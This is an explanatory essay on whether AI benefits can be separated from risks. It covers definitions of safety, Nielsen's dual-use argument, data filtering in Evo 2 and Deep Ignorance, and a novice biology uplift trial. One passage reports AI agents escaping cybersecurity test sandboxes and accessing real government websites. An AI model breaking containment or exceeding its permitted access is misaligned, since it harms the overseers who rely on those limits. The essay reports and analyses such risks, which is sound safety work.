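# The benefits and risks of AI: whether a beneficial system can also be safe

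## What do "beneficial" and "safe" mean when said of an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising images or planning a series of actions. Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose systems, which can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Doctors, researchers and programmers already find them useful. But criminals use them for scams and cyberattacks, and the systems also fail when no one intends harm, for instance by giving a false answer that looks right. Politicians, companies and scientists therefore tend to mention the benefits and risks of AI together.

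That pairing can carry three quite different claims:

- The benefits and the risks of AI are inseparable, so nobody can remove the risks without losing benefits as well.
- An AI system can be both beneficial and safe.
- An AI system that is beneficial is therefore safe.

People often conflate different claims about whether a beneficial AI system can also be safe. Whether any of these claims is true depends on what "beneficial" and "safe" mean. "Safe" has two meanings, and the same system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other.

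### The pairing since 2015

An early example is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute now counts more than 11,000 signatures. The signatories thought that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and they asked for research on how to reap its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The word "safe" does not occur in the letter. Its signatories wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial", which they explained as doing what people want them to do.

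Governments brought in the word eight years later. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They described "enormous global opportunities" and "significant risks", including the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. They wanted safe AI in order to realise the opportunities. The British government's summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), more bluntly presents safety as the means of unlocking the benefits. Both texts assume that a system can be beneficial and safe at once. But the governments also asked for regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks", which sounds more like weighing one against the other.

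The same summit led to a series of scientific reviews. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the claim of inseparability. It states that the capabilities that make general-purpose systems useful also create new risks. For example, a system that writes working code can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone to plan an attack. The report also holds that AI will reach its full potential only if people manage the risks, so it does not treat benefit and safety as incompatible.

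None of these documents contains the argument that an AI system is safe because it is beneficial. People rarely state that inference as a thesis, but they seem to make it without noticing, partly for psychological reasons.

### Benefit, risk and what lies between them

A benefit is an improvement in someone's life, work or knowledge compared with what would have happened without the system. Its size therefore depends on the alternative. If a chatbot gives a patient the same diagnosis that a doctor would have given that afternoon, the benefit is getting the diagnosis a few hours sooner.

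Risk, like benefit, can be measured against what is already available. Marginal risk is the risk that one system adds to the risk that other systems and tools already pose, so a model that repeats what any library holds adds little. Uplift is the ability that a system gives a person beyond what existing tools provide. It can be a benefit or a risk, since the same gain in laboratory skill could help a vaccine researcher or a would-be poisoner. Knowledge or a capability that serves both helpful and harmful ends is called "dual use".

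Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Bengio and colleagues define it this way, as does ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft technical standards. The word also has other uses. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five technical meanings, including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its statistical expectation value. According to Oxford University Press' *Risk and uncertainty*, engineers often prefer the last of these, which they calculate by multiplying the probability of the event by the size of the harm.

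Multiplying a harm's probability by its size discards information, so "multiplied by" is not equivalent to "combined with". A certain loss of 50 lives and a 1% chance of losing 5,000 both give a product of 50, but the first is a steady toll that a health service can plan around, while the second is a disaster that may never happen. The 1% chance is a tail risk, a small probability of a very large harm, which averages and short records can hide.

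A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk without changing what the system is for. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who has access. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and every product has some, according to ISO/IEC, which also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designing out the hazard comes first, because guards can fail or people can get round them, and instructions come last, because users may not follow them.

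Capability and alignment also describe an AI system, but neither is the same as safety. A system's capability is what it can do, whether or not it tends to do it. Its alignment is the degree to which its goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. A system that perfectly obeys a poisoner is aligned with its user and dangerous to everyone else, while a weak system that ignores its instructions may harm nobody. Bengio and colleagues note that "alignment" can refer to the intentions of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole, and that these may conflict.

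### Two senses of "safe"

Hardly anyone who works on safety uses "safe" to mean free of all risk. William Lowrance, in a passage reprinted in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, argued that nothing can be absolutely free of risk and that safety therefore comes in degrees. But the public often takes "safe" to mean completely risk-free. ISO/IEC consider this misunderstanding common enough that they advise against using the adjective at all. For example, they prefer the name "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

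If some risk always remains, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. There are two ways to go about it.

A system is safe in the threshold sense when its risk is below a fixed limit, regardless of its benefits. ISO/IEC uses roughly this sense when it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A system is safe in the balancing sense when its benefits outweigh its risks. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) uses this sense for medical devices, tying their safety to probable health benefits that outweigh probable risks.

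Benefit and safety are harder to separate in practice than in theory. ISO/IEC list the current values of society, cost effectiveness, and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable among the factors that can determine a tolerable level of risk. They expect people to revisit that level as technology improves. Choosing the limit therefore involves some weighing, but the limit is still a threshold because, once it is set, a product that exceeds it does not become safe by being useful.

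### A system that saves lives and fails the limit

Suppose that an AI system saves 100 lives a year by helping laboratories design vaccines, but that each year there is also a 1% chance that someone uses it to start an outbreak that kills 5,000 people. These numbers are made up, and the arithmetic assumes that the chance is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others.

The expected number of deaths a year is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. Since the system also saves 100 lives a year, it saves a net 50 on average. It is therefore safe in the balancing sense, at least if one simply adds up lives.

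Suppose a regulator forbids any system with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing over 1,000 people. The vaccine system exceeds that limit by a factor of 10,000. It would exceed it by the same factor if it saved 10,000 lives a year, and the limit would then keep a system off the market that saves 9,950 lives a year on average. Defenders of the limit have to accept that loss of life, and people who would judge the system by its average effect have to accept the risk of an outbreak.

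The average also doesn't match any actual year. In 99 years out of 100, the system saves 100 people and kills nobody. In the remaining year it saves 100 and kills 5,000, as many as it saves in 50 years. The chance of getting through ten years without an outbreak is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. After a decade without one, the developer could truthfully report 1,000 lives saved and no deaths. The chance of an outbreak passes 50% only after about 69 years.

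Nor does the clean decade do much to show what the yearly chance is:

| Yearly chance of the outbreak | Expected deaths a year | Expected net lives saved a year | Chance of ten clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 95 | 99% |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 2% | 100 | 0 | 82% |
| 5% | 250 | −150 | 60% |

In the long run, the system in the bottom row kills far more people than it saves, but it has more than a 50% chance of killing no one in its first ten years.

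*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts commercial flying at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. At that rate, an airline that makes 160,000 flights a year has roughly a 1% yearly chance of a fatal accident, the same percentage as the vaccine system. So 1% is not alarming by itself, but the two cases differ in severity and evidence. An airliner carries a few hundred people at most, whereas the outbreak would kill 5,000. The world's airlines also fly so often that anyone can count the accidents and check the rate. The industry took about 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100, and it learned a good deal from crashes along the way, but nobody would want to learn the rate of 5,000-death outbreaks by waiting for them to happen.

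The example assumes that the probability is known to be 1%. Hansson's fifth meaning of "risk" covers decisions with known probabilities, but decisions about advanced AI are mostly not of that kind. The governments at Bletchley attributed part of the danger to capabilities that people do not fully understand and find hard to predict. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that engineers use safety strategies partly to cope with hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. A safety margin or barrier can therefore be worth having even when the probability of harm is unknown.

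### A net gain can hide a loser

The figure of 50 lives a year does not show whose lives they are. Suppose country A has the laboratories and the money for vaccines, so all 100 of the people saved each year live there. An outbreak can spread across borders, so suppose half of its victims live in A and half in B. Country A then gains 100 lives a year and loses 25 on average, for a net gain of 75, while country B gains none and loses an average of 25. The total is still 50, and it would be the same whether or not A compensated B out of its gains.

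The benefits of AI are unevenly distributed. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But many of the risks are international by nature, as the governments at Bletchley agreed. A person who has never used a chatbot can still catch an engineered disease or lose access to a hospital after a cyberattack. Calling a system "beneficial" therefore requires saying whom it benefits and by how much, because the same system may be only a risk to others.

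### How the three claims come apart

The vaccine system is beneficial on average but unsafe by the regulator's limit, so the claim that a beneficial system is therefore safe is false in the threshold sense of "safe". In the balancing sense, "beneficial" and "safe" both mean that the good outweighs the bad, so the claim is close to a tautology and gives no information about outbreaks. It is therefore worth testing only in the threshold sense. Some disagreements over whether a useful system is safe probably arise because people are using "safe" in different senses.

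Benefit is also poor evidence of safety because it usually comes from the intended use. Safety, as ISO/IEC understand it, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well, which a count of vaccines does not measure.

Every beneficial system on the market could still be safe if a strict regulator let only systems below the limit reach the public. They would be safe because of the regulator's screening, not because they were beneficial. A buyer who inferred safety from benefit would be right by luck, and would go wrong as soon as the screening failed.

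A single example is enough to establish that a system can be both beneficial and safe, so this claim is much weaker than the claim that every beneficial system is safe. The stronger claim implies the weaker one if at least one beneficial system exists, but the reverse does not hold. A vaccine tool that meets the safety limit shows that such tools are possible, but the next one may not meet it.

Whether a risk can be separated from the benefit is a further question, and an inseparable risk can still be tolerable. A kitchen knife cuts fingers with the same edge that cuts bread, but households keep knives because the risk is small. If the 1% chance of an outbreak came from the same knowledge that makes the vaccines work, however, nobody could bring this system under the limit without giving up the vaccines.

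Separating some of a system's risk from its benefit may also not be enough to make it safe. Suppose that engineers find a filter that cuts the yearly chance of an outbreak from 1% to 0.1% without hindering vaccine research. The risk is still 1,000 times the limit. If the filter instead cut the chance to one in ten million, the system would be both beneficial and safe. How far a real filter could reduce the risk before it began to hinder vaccine research depends on how much the helpful and harmful uses have in common.

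## Why might the benefits and risks of AI be inseparable?

The helpful and harmful uses of the vaccine system might have almost everything in common, since a laboratory that knows how a virus spreads can use that knowledge to slow the spread or speed it up. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute who has worked on quantum computing and written a book about neural networks, argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that the same is true of any deep understanding of the world, and so of any AI system powerful enough to provide it. He concludes that nobody can make powerful AI safe by working on the AI alone.

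### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen's main example is AI models that help biologists design viruses. That sounds alarming, but doctors already use modified viruses as medicines, for instance to deliver a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. His argument runs as follows:

1. A model is useful for designing viruses only if it captures how biology works.
2. That understanding is value-free. How a virus evades the immune system is a fact, and the fact is neither good nor bad.
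3. The benefits come from control. To make a viral therapy, researchers have to control how well the virus evades immunity, how fast it spreads and how often it kills. People who learn to turn these down can very often turn them up.
4. A deep enough understanding of the world is therefore dual use.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Nielsen admits in a footnote is "only a heuristic". Nuclear weapons are an exception, because they depend on a runaway chain reaction, which nobody gets by adjusting a beneficial process in the wrong direction. Here he relies instead on the broader point that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also underpinned the bomb. It is hard to see how people could have had the benefits without the weapons becoming possible.

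He also concedes that logic cannot settle whether deeper understanding produces more good than harm. He considers this an empirical question about our particular universe, and says the good and the bad have so far been thoroughly mixed.

If Nielsen is right, deep knowledge will nearly always have harmful uses, but these may be hard to carry out and may do less harm than the knowledge does good. For example, an anaesthetist who knows which dose keeps a patient asleep also has a good idea which dose would kill. Hospitals guard against misuse with training, locked cabinets and other people in the room, rather than by trying to separate the two pieces of knowledge.

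The words "deep enough" also limit Nielsen's argument to systems that understand a whole field well enough to design new things in it. The argument doesn't cover a program that only marks possible tumours on X-rays, which can do a lot of good but is of little use to a poisoner.

### Making matches safe

Nielsen compares making a powerful AI system safe to making matches safe. Societies build with materials that resist burning, enforce fire codes, install alarms and pay fire brigades, rather than relying on guardrails for matches. According to Nielsen, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. He thinks AI will need a similar effort outside the systems themselves, which he calls "external alignment".

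A safety match lights only on a prepared surface, so it is less likely to catch fire in someone's pocket, but it does not stop an arsonist. Safeguards on AI might work in much the same way, preventing a good deal of accidental harm and casual misuse while doing little to stop a determined attacker. They would still be worth having, even if they could not contain harm once it occurred.

Matches are also cheap and simple to make, whereas only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems. Nielsen does not expect this limit to help for long. He thinks armed forces and many companies will find reasons to build versions without guardrails, and that other people will strip the guardrails from any model whose code and parameters are public.

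Nielsen also doubts that companies will pay for the necessary safety measures. Airlines have strong reasons to prevent crashes, because crashes are visible to everyone and immediately harm both the airlines and their passengers. Markets supply much less safety when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. He expects many of the harms of advanced AI to be of these kinds. For example, a company that sells a drug-design model will take credit for the drugs, but it probably won't take responsibility for a weapon that someone else makes with the same know-how.

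### Knowledge, skill and independence

Benefits and risks can depend on the same general-purpose skills, as well as on the same knowledge. A model that writes persuasive letters can be used to get patients to attend a cancer screening or to talk a pensioner out of her savings, and both letters may use the same techniques. The developer can't prevent the harmful use by deleting dangerous knowledge, because the skill doesn't require any. The two uses differ in who is writing and why, which the request may not reveal.

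Autonomy is a third link between the benefits and risks of AI. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. It saves people time because they do not have to check every step, but it can do damage in the unchecked steps without anyone noticing.

As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful. If nobody checks the steps, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A person who checks every step and catches every harmful one removes the risk, but at a minute per step this takes over three hours. If she checks only every tenth step, it takes 20 minutes, and the chance of harm is still about 16%.

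If the only dangerous steps are 20 that the user can recognise beforehand, such as those that spend money or delete files, she can check only those and remove the whole risk in 20 minutes. So how much of the benefit she has to give up depends on whether she knows which steps are dangerous.

In recent months, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the closed environments of cybersecurity tests and reached real systems, according to *סם אלטמן*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes. In September 2026, OpenAI froze the training of new models after its agents had accessed US government websites during tests. These incidents did not require a criminal user. The freeze reduced the risk, but it also delayed any benefits from the new models.

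Nielsen treats loss of control over an AI system as a special case of a wider problem, too much destructive power in one place. Nielsen (2024) argued in an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, that how much power a very powerful system confers matters more than whether it has an operator or operates itself. An obedient system in the hands of a doomsday cult could be as dangerous as one that obeys nobody. This seems right about the size of the possible harm, but whether the system obeys its operator still matters for prevention. Checking customers' identities could keep a cult from using an agent, but it would not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer.

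### A strong claim and a weak one

People who call the benefits and risks of AI inseparable may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that no separation is possible, so every reduction in risk brings a corresponding reduction in benefit. The weak claim is that people can remove some of the risk, but not all of it, and only by giving something up.

The mathematician John von Neumann made the strong claim in a 1955 essay, which Nielsen quotes at length, on whether humanity could survive technology. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together, he wrote, that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought the danger came from technological power itself rather than any single invention. He expected no general cure, so he advised making a long series of small, correct decisions.

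Some technologies' benefits can be separated from their risks. Nielsen lists leaded petrol among the inventions whose makers meant well but caused great suffering. Refiners eventually removed the lead, and cars run without it. This is an easy case because the lead in the air was a side effect that no driver wanted. Nielsen's argument is about harms that someone might cause on purpose, using the same control that produces the benefit.

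Nuclear weapons are a better test. Much of the relevant physics is public, and Nielsen reports that at least two people came up with plausible designs for home-made bombs after reading a book on the subject. Such people can't build a bomb because they lack fissile material, which the nuclear states have controlled fairly well. Governments have therefore kept the bomb from most people without withholding quantum mechanics from anyone. The separation is only partial, since the nuclear states still have enough warheads to destroy every city with more than 100,000 people. Still, when the same knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses, the benefits can be partly separated from the risks if the harmful use also needs something scarce.

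The same reasoning applies within a single AI model. Suppose vaccine research draws on facts 1 to 8 and an attack requires all of facts 6 to 10. A developer can stop the attack by withholding fact 10, which vaccine research doesn't use. If the attack requires only facts 6 to 8, the developer can still stop it by withholding fact 8, but this also stops every vaccine project that needs that fact. If two out of 20 projects need it, the other 18 can continue. The strong claim would hold only if every project needed every fact that the attack needs, because withholding any of them would then end all the research.

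Separating the benefits from the risks is harder in practice than it looks, even though an attack needs all of its ingredients and a defender has to remove only one. Someone has to know what to withhold, and the attacker may still find the missing fact in a library, or a capable model may work it out from the others. When there are many possible attacks, the developer has to block each of them, and the losses to research add up.

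Nielsen opens his essay with a danger that experts failed to foresee. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons because they believed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would be inert. It was not, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. A developer who filters a model's knowledge faces the same difficulty, because the developer cannot withhold knowledge that nobody has recognized as dangerous.

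Only the weak claim holds in all of these cases. But it covers everything from a filter that barely affects the product to one that ruins it, and only measurement can show how large the effect is. Nielsen's language often suggests the strong claim, as when he calls a powerful and stably aligned AI system an oxymoron. His evidence supports only his narrower argument that guardrails inside a model are fragile, so people will have to supply much of the safety elsewhere.

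### How fast can defence move?

Partly separating AI's benefits from its risks is tolerable if people can cope with the risk that remains. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that they cannot. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing destructive acts and at global governance.

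Nielsen calls a similar idea a "recipe for ruin". He means a simple, inexpensive recipe that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people are likely to discover one eventually if institutions stay as they are, and that artificial superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would lead them to discover it sooner.

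He admits that his support for that forecast is thin and rests largely on intuitions people pick up from their training. Physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter, while economists, he suspects, mostly do not. He also notes that anyone who could describe a recipe for ruin in convincing detail would have a good reason not to publish it. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. The historical record is also ambiguous. A senior American admiral who knew explosives well was sure the atomic bomb would never go off, which shows how badly experts can misjudge what is possible. But the bomb turned out to need scarce material and a large state programme, so it was not a recipe for ruin.

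In his 2026 essay, Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since vulnerability comes in degrees. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering has made it possible for smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

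How much this matters depends on the speed of defence. New threats often require a response from the whole of society, which can go only as fast as its institutions, while the speed of discovery depends on technology. Suppose, as an illustration, that researchers discover one serious new threat every ten years, that it takes five years to put a defence in place, and that each undefended threat has a 1% chance a year of leading to an attack. On average, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 threats are then undefended at any time, which gives an average of one attack every 200 years. The table shows what happens if AI makes discovery ten times faster.

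| New threats a year | Years until a defence is in place | Threats open at any time, on average | Average years between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 |

Faster discovery does no damage here if defence speeds up by the same factor, but if defence doesn't speed up at all, attacks become ten times as frequent, even though no single threat is worse than the old ones.

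### Choosing what comes first

The most hopeful reply to Nielsen is that the tools that create a threat can also counter it. A model that can design a dangerous virus could also design the vaccine. Nielsen takes this seriously and mentions a proposal by Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs Red Queen Bio, for wearable devices that would detect a pathogen and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. He also credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of what property costs in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common enough, a rich society might be able to protect its buildings against germs much as it now protects them against fire.

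Nielsen calls both ideas speculative, and both would take years to put in place. Slow deployment is a general difficulty with using AI for defence. Suppose that, of the five years in the example, designing the defence takes one year, and testing it, manufacturing it and persuading people to use it takes four. An AI system that designs defences instantly would cut the delay to four years, but attacks would still come every 25 years instead of every 200. The attacker also doesn't need a regulator's approval or public consent.

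Some technologies favour the defender from the start. Good encryption takes the sender almost no effort and can make a message practically impossible for an eavesdropper to read. Nielsen hopes that related methods could let companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, or let inspectors check warheads, without exposing anybody's secrets. Such technologies are dual use, since criminals also encrypt their messages, but they can still greatly improve safety on balance, even though the underlying mathematics is value-free.

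If some technologies favour defence, it makes sense to build them first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a strategy called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He accepts that people will probably invent most of these technologies eventually, and aims to change the order in which they arrive. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield. Long-range missiles held by many countries are far less dangerous if an effective shield already exists than if it comes later.

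People can at least partly choose the order in which technologies are developed. Not every invention is inevitable. Nielsen points out that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that almost all of them will never exist. Which ones do exist depends on what people decide to fund and forbid.

Still, it can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. A country with a working missile shield could attack others with less fear of retaliation, so its neighbours might reasonably see the shield as a threat. General-purpose AI is even harder to classify, because the same model speeds up work on both protective and dangerous technologies. Developers also have little reason to wait for a defence if they expect their rivals to go ahead without one.

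Some threats might have no defence. Nielsen calls these "dominant recipes for ruin" and gives the admittedly implausible example of a cheap way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. The only protection against such a threat is to suppress the branch of science that leads to it. Differential development then amounts to prohibition, and all the benefits of that branch are lost too, so something like the strong claim could be true in this case.

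### The price of preventing all misuse

Prohibition and screening require somebody to enforce them. Nielsen notes that surveillance plays an important part in fire, nuclear and aviation safety, and that it gives those who do the watching power over the people they watch. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used a related worry to argue for accepting some of the risks of AI.

In an interview for the first edition of Politico's newsletter and podcast Decoded, published on October 4, 2026, Sam Altman said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*, he would not accept a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse if it meant that a single laboratory held the technology and decided how to distribute its benefits. He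 called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He also predicted that people would do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI.

According to the Swedish news site Realtid's summary of Altman's reasoning, nobody can build an AI system entirely free of misuse, and trying to remove every risk could concentrate control in a few hands, which is itself a risk. The summary is more explicit than Altman's published quotations. Globes gives a similar account.

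Nielsen's argument about knowledge leaves out the problem of who would control the safeguards. Even if engineers could perfectly separate the helpful uses of AI from the harmful ones, somebody would have to decide which uses counted as harmful and who could have access. That person or company would hold a great deal of power and could abuse it, so a safeguard that lowers the risk of harmful use can raise the risk of abuse of power.

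The argument is strong against letting one company control advanced AI, but much weaker against more limited controls. Preventing all misuse may well require extreme control, but preventing much of it may not. Banks, for example, stop many frauds without one bank holding all the money. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules the company proposes would apply only to the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Altman has a commercial interest in wide access because his company sells it, though that does not make him wrong.

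Even if Altman's prediction about good and bad uses came true, the harm could still outweigh the good. A bad use that does 5,000 times as much harm as the average good use does good would outweigh 1,000 good uses. The people who suffer from the scams may also not be the people who benefit. Adam Carlson, a pollster and one of the milder critics quoted in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), complained that Altman had talked of accepting bad things without specifying what he meant. Altman did name hacks and scams, but he didn't say how many would be too many.

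Stanciuc reports that he would not want the world to accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. He therefore weighs scams against the benefits of AI, but considers catastrophic risks unacceptable whatever the benefits. This position is coherent and probably common.

Altman's position assumes, however, that the tolerable harms can be separated from the intolerable ones. Common Dreams quotes him as expecting some bad things to happen "as society figures out the resilience". That is reasonable for scams, because a society can survive a wave of fraud and learn from it, but it is a poor plan for a threat whose first occurrence is the most damaging. If the skills that make AI useful to everyone also enable a few people to cause a catastrophe, wide access to the benefits also gives those people the means to cause it. Altman would then have to give up either wide access or the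 limit on intolerable harms.

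## Can dangerous capabilities be withheld while useful ones are kept?

Altman's goals of wide access and a limit on intolerable harms are compatible only if someone can prevent the intolerable uses of AI while keeping the useful ones. Developers have tried to do this by excluding dangerous material from a model's training and restricting who can use the model. Some researchers would go further and build systems that answer questions but do not act. How well each approach works depends on what it removes, what useful ability is lost as well, and how long the removal lasts.

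An experiment with drug-design software shows how much useful ability can be at stake when a dangerous capability is withheld. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how Fabio Urbina and colleagues deliberately misused their own company's software. The software proposes new molecules and normally marks down any that it predicts will be toxic, but the researchers had it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be even more poisonous. The researchers made none of them, so the danger of the new ones is only predicted, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules.

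Removing the software's information about toxicity would have prevented this, but a drug company needs that information to reject poisonous drugs. As Nielsen argued, people who can reduce a property can usually increase it too. Withholding information is more promising when most users never need it.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Evo 2 is an AI model that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Its developers built it because, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), biologists still can't predict the effects of many genetic changes or design new biological systems with much skill. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the team trained the model on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 genomes. It then published the training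 data, the code and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download and modify such an "open-weight" model, and the developers cannot recall the copies, so any safeguard had to be inside the model before its release.

The team left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals, plants and fungi. According to ScienceBlog, the omission worked as intended. Evo 2 does no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses, and when testers tried to get it to produce proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

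Evo 2 still covers humans, plants, bacteria and the viruses that infect bacteria, so the exclusion leaves most of biology in. But it excludes viruses based on what they infect rather than how dangerous they are. A scientist studying a virus that attacks wheat gets little help from the model, although that virus cannot make anyone ill. The rule also excludes the kind of virus that, in modified form, delivers the gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, because it infects people. This simple rule is easy to apply and check, but it also removes harmless and even medically useful knowledge.

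ScienceBlog calls the exclusion a meaningful measure but not a permanent guarantee. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* supports this, reporting that later training can restore some of the missing ability.

Language models learn from much messier material than genomes, since a dangerous fact may turn up in a textbook, a news story or a forum post. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could still work. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from everything. For the others, the researchers filtered out documents on dual-use biology:

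1. A program searched every document for terms from a list typical of the subject. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the documents in the main stage of training.
2. Under the strong filter, the researchers discarded all the rest.
3. Under the weak filter, they did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage a small language model read the flagged documents and cleared those it classed as harmless.

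In the final stage, the strong filter removed 9.36% of documents and the weak one removed 4.96%, so the second reading kept nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Testing a model for missing knowledge was difficult because it could guess some answers from how the choices were written. The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version in which a model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On multiple choice,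 they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles how a finished model processes a dangerous topic.

The filtered models lost little or nothing on tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, and school and college biology. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of the biology comparison, because those subjects overlapped too much with the test of dangerous knowledge. That makes sense for measuring damage to unrelated knowledge, but it leaves out the fields whose researchers are most likely to miss what the filter removed. One of the six topics in the danger test is viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry gene therapies, so a model that scores low on it is safer but less useful for medicine. The experiment shows that filtering barely reduces a model's usefulness to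 a historian or a programmer, but not how much it reduces its usefulness to a virologist.

The removal was fairly durable. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the further training used harmless text. Still, O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that someone able to do a little further training could probably do more. They think collecting good enough material would be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

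Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads after training. When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models could find it. This is a weakness in a model with a search tool, at least if the information is public, although a person could then search for it as well. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage for a model that stays on a company's own servers. The company could train the model without the dangerous knowledge, which the general public doesn't need, and give trusted users such as virologists a database that contains it.

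These models were small and weaker than others of the same size, so the results may not carry over to more capable ones. Filtering also works better for removing facts than habits. Other researchers who filtered out toxic language found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because answering a virology question requires precise knowledge, while producing toxic language does not.

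### How much would the knowledge have helped?

Removing knowledge from a model lowers the risk only if the knowledge would have helped an attacker. Tests on a computer cannot establish whether it would have, because biology also takes manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

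The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

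The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

This null result is only weak evidence that models don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with a model and 19% without, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, though this too could be due to chance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

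After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that novices with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those with the internet alone. But the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have made no difference or even hindered the novices. The trial makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

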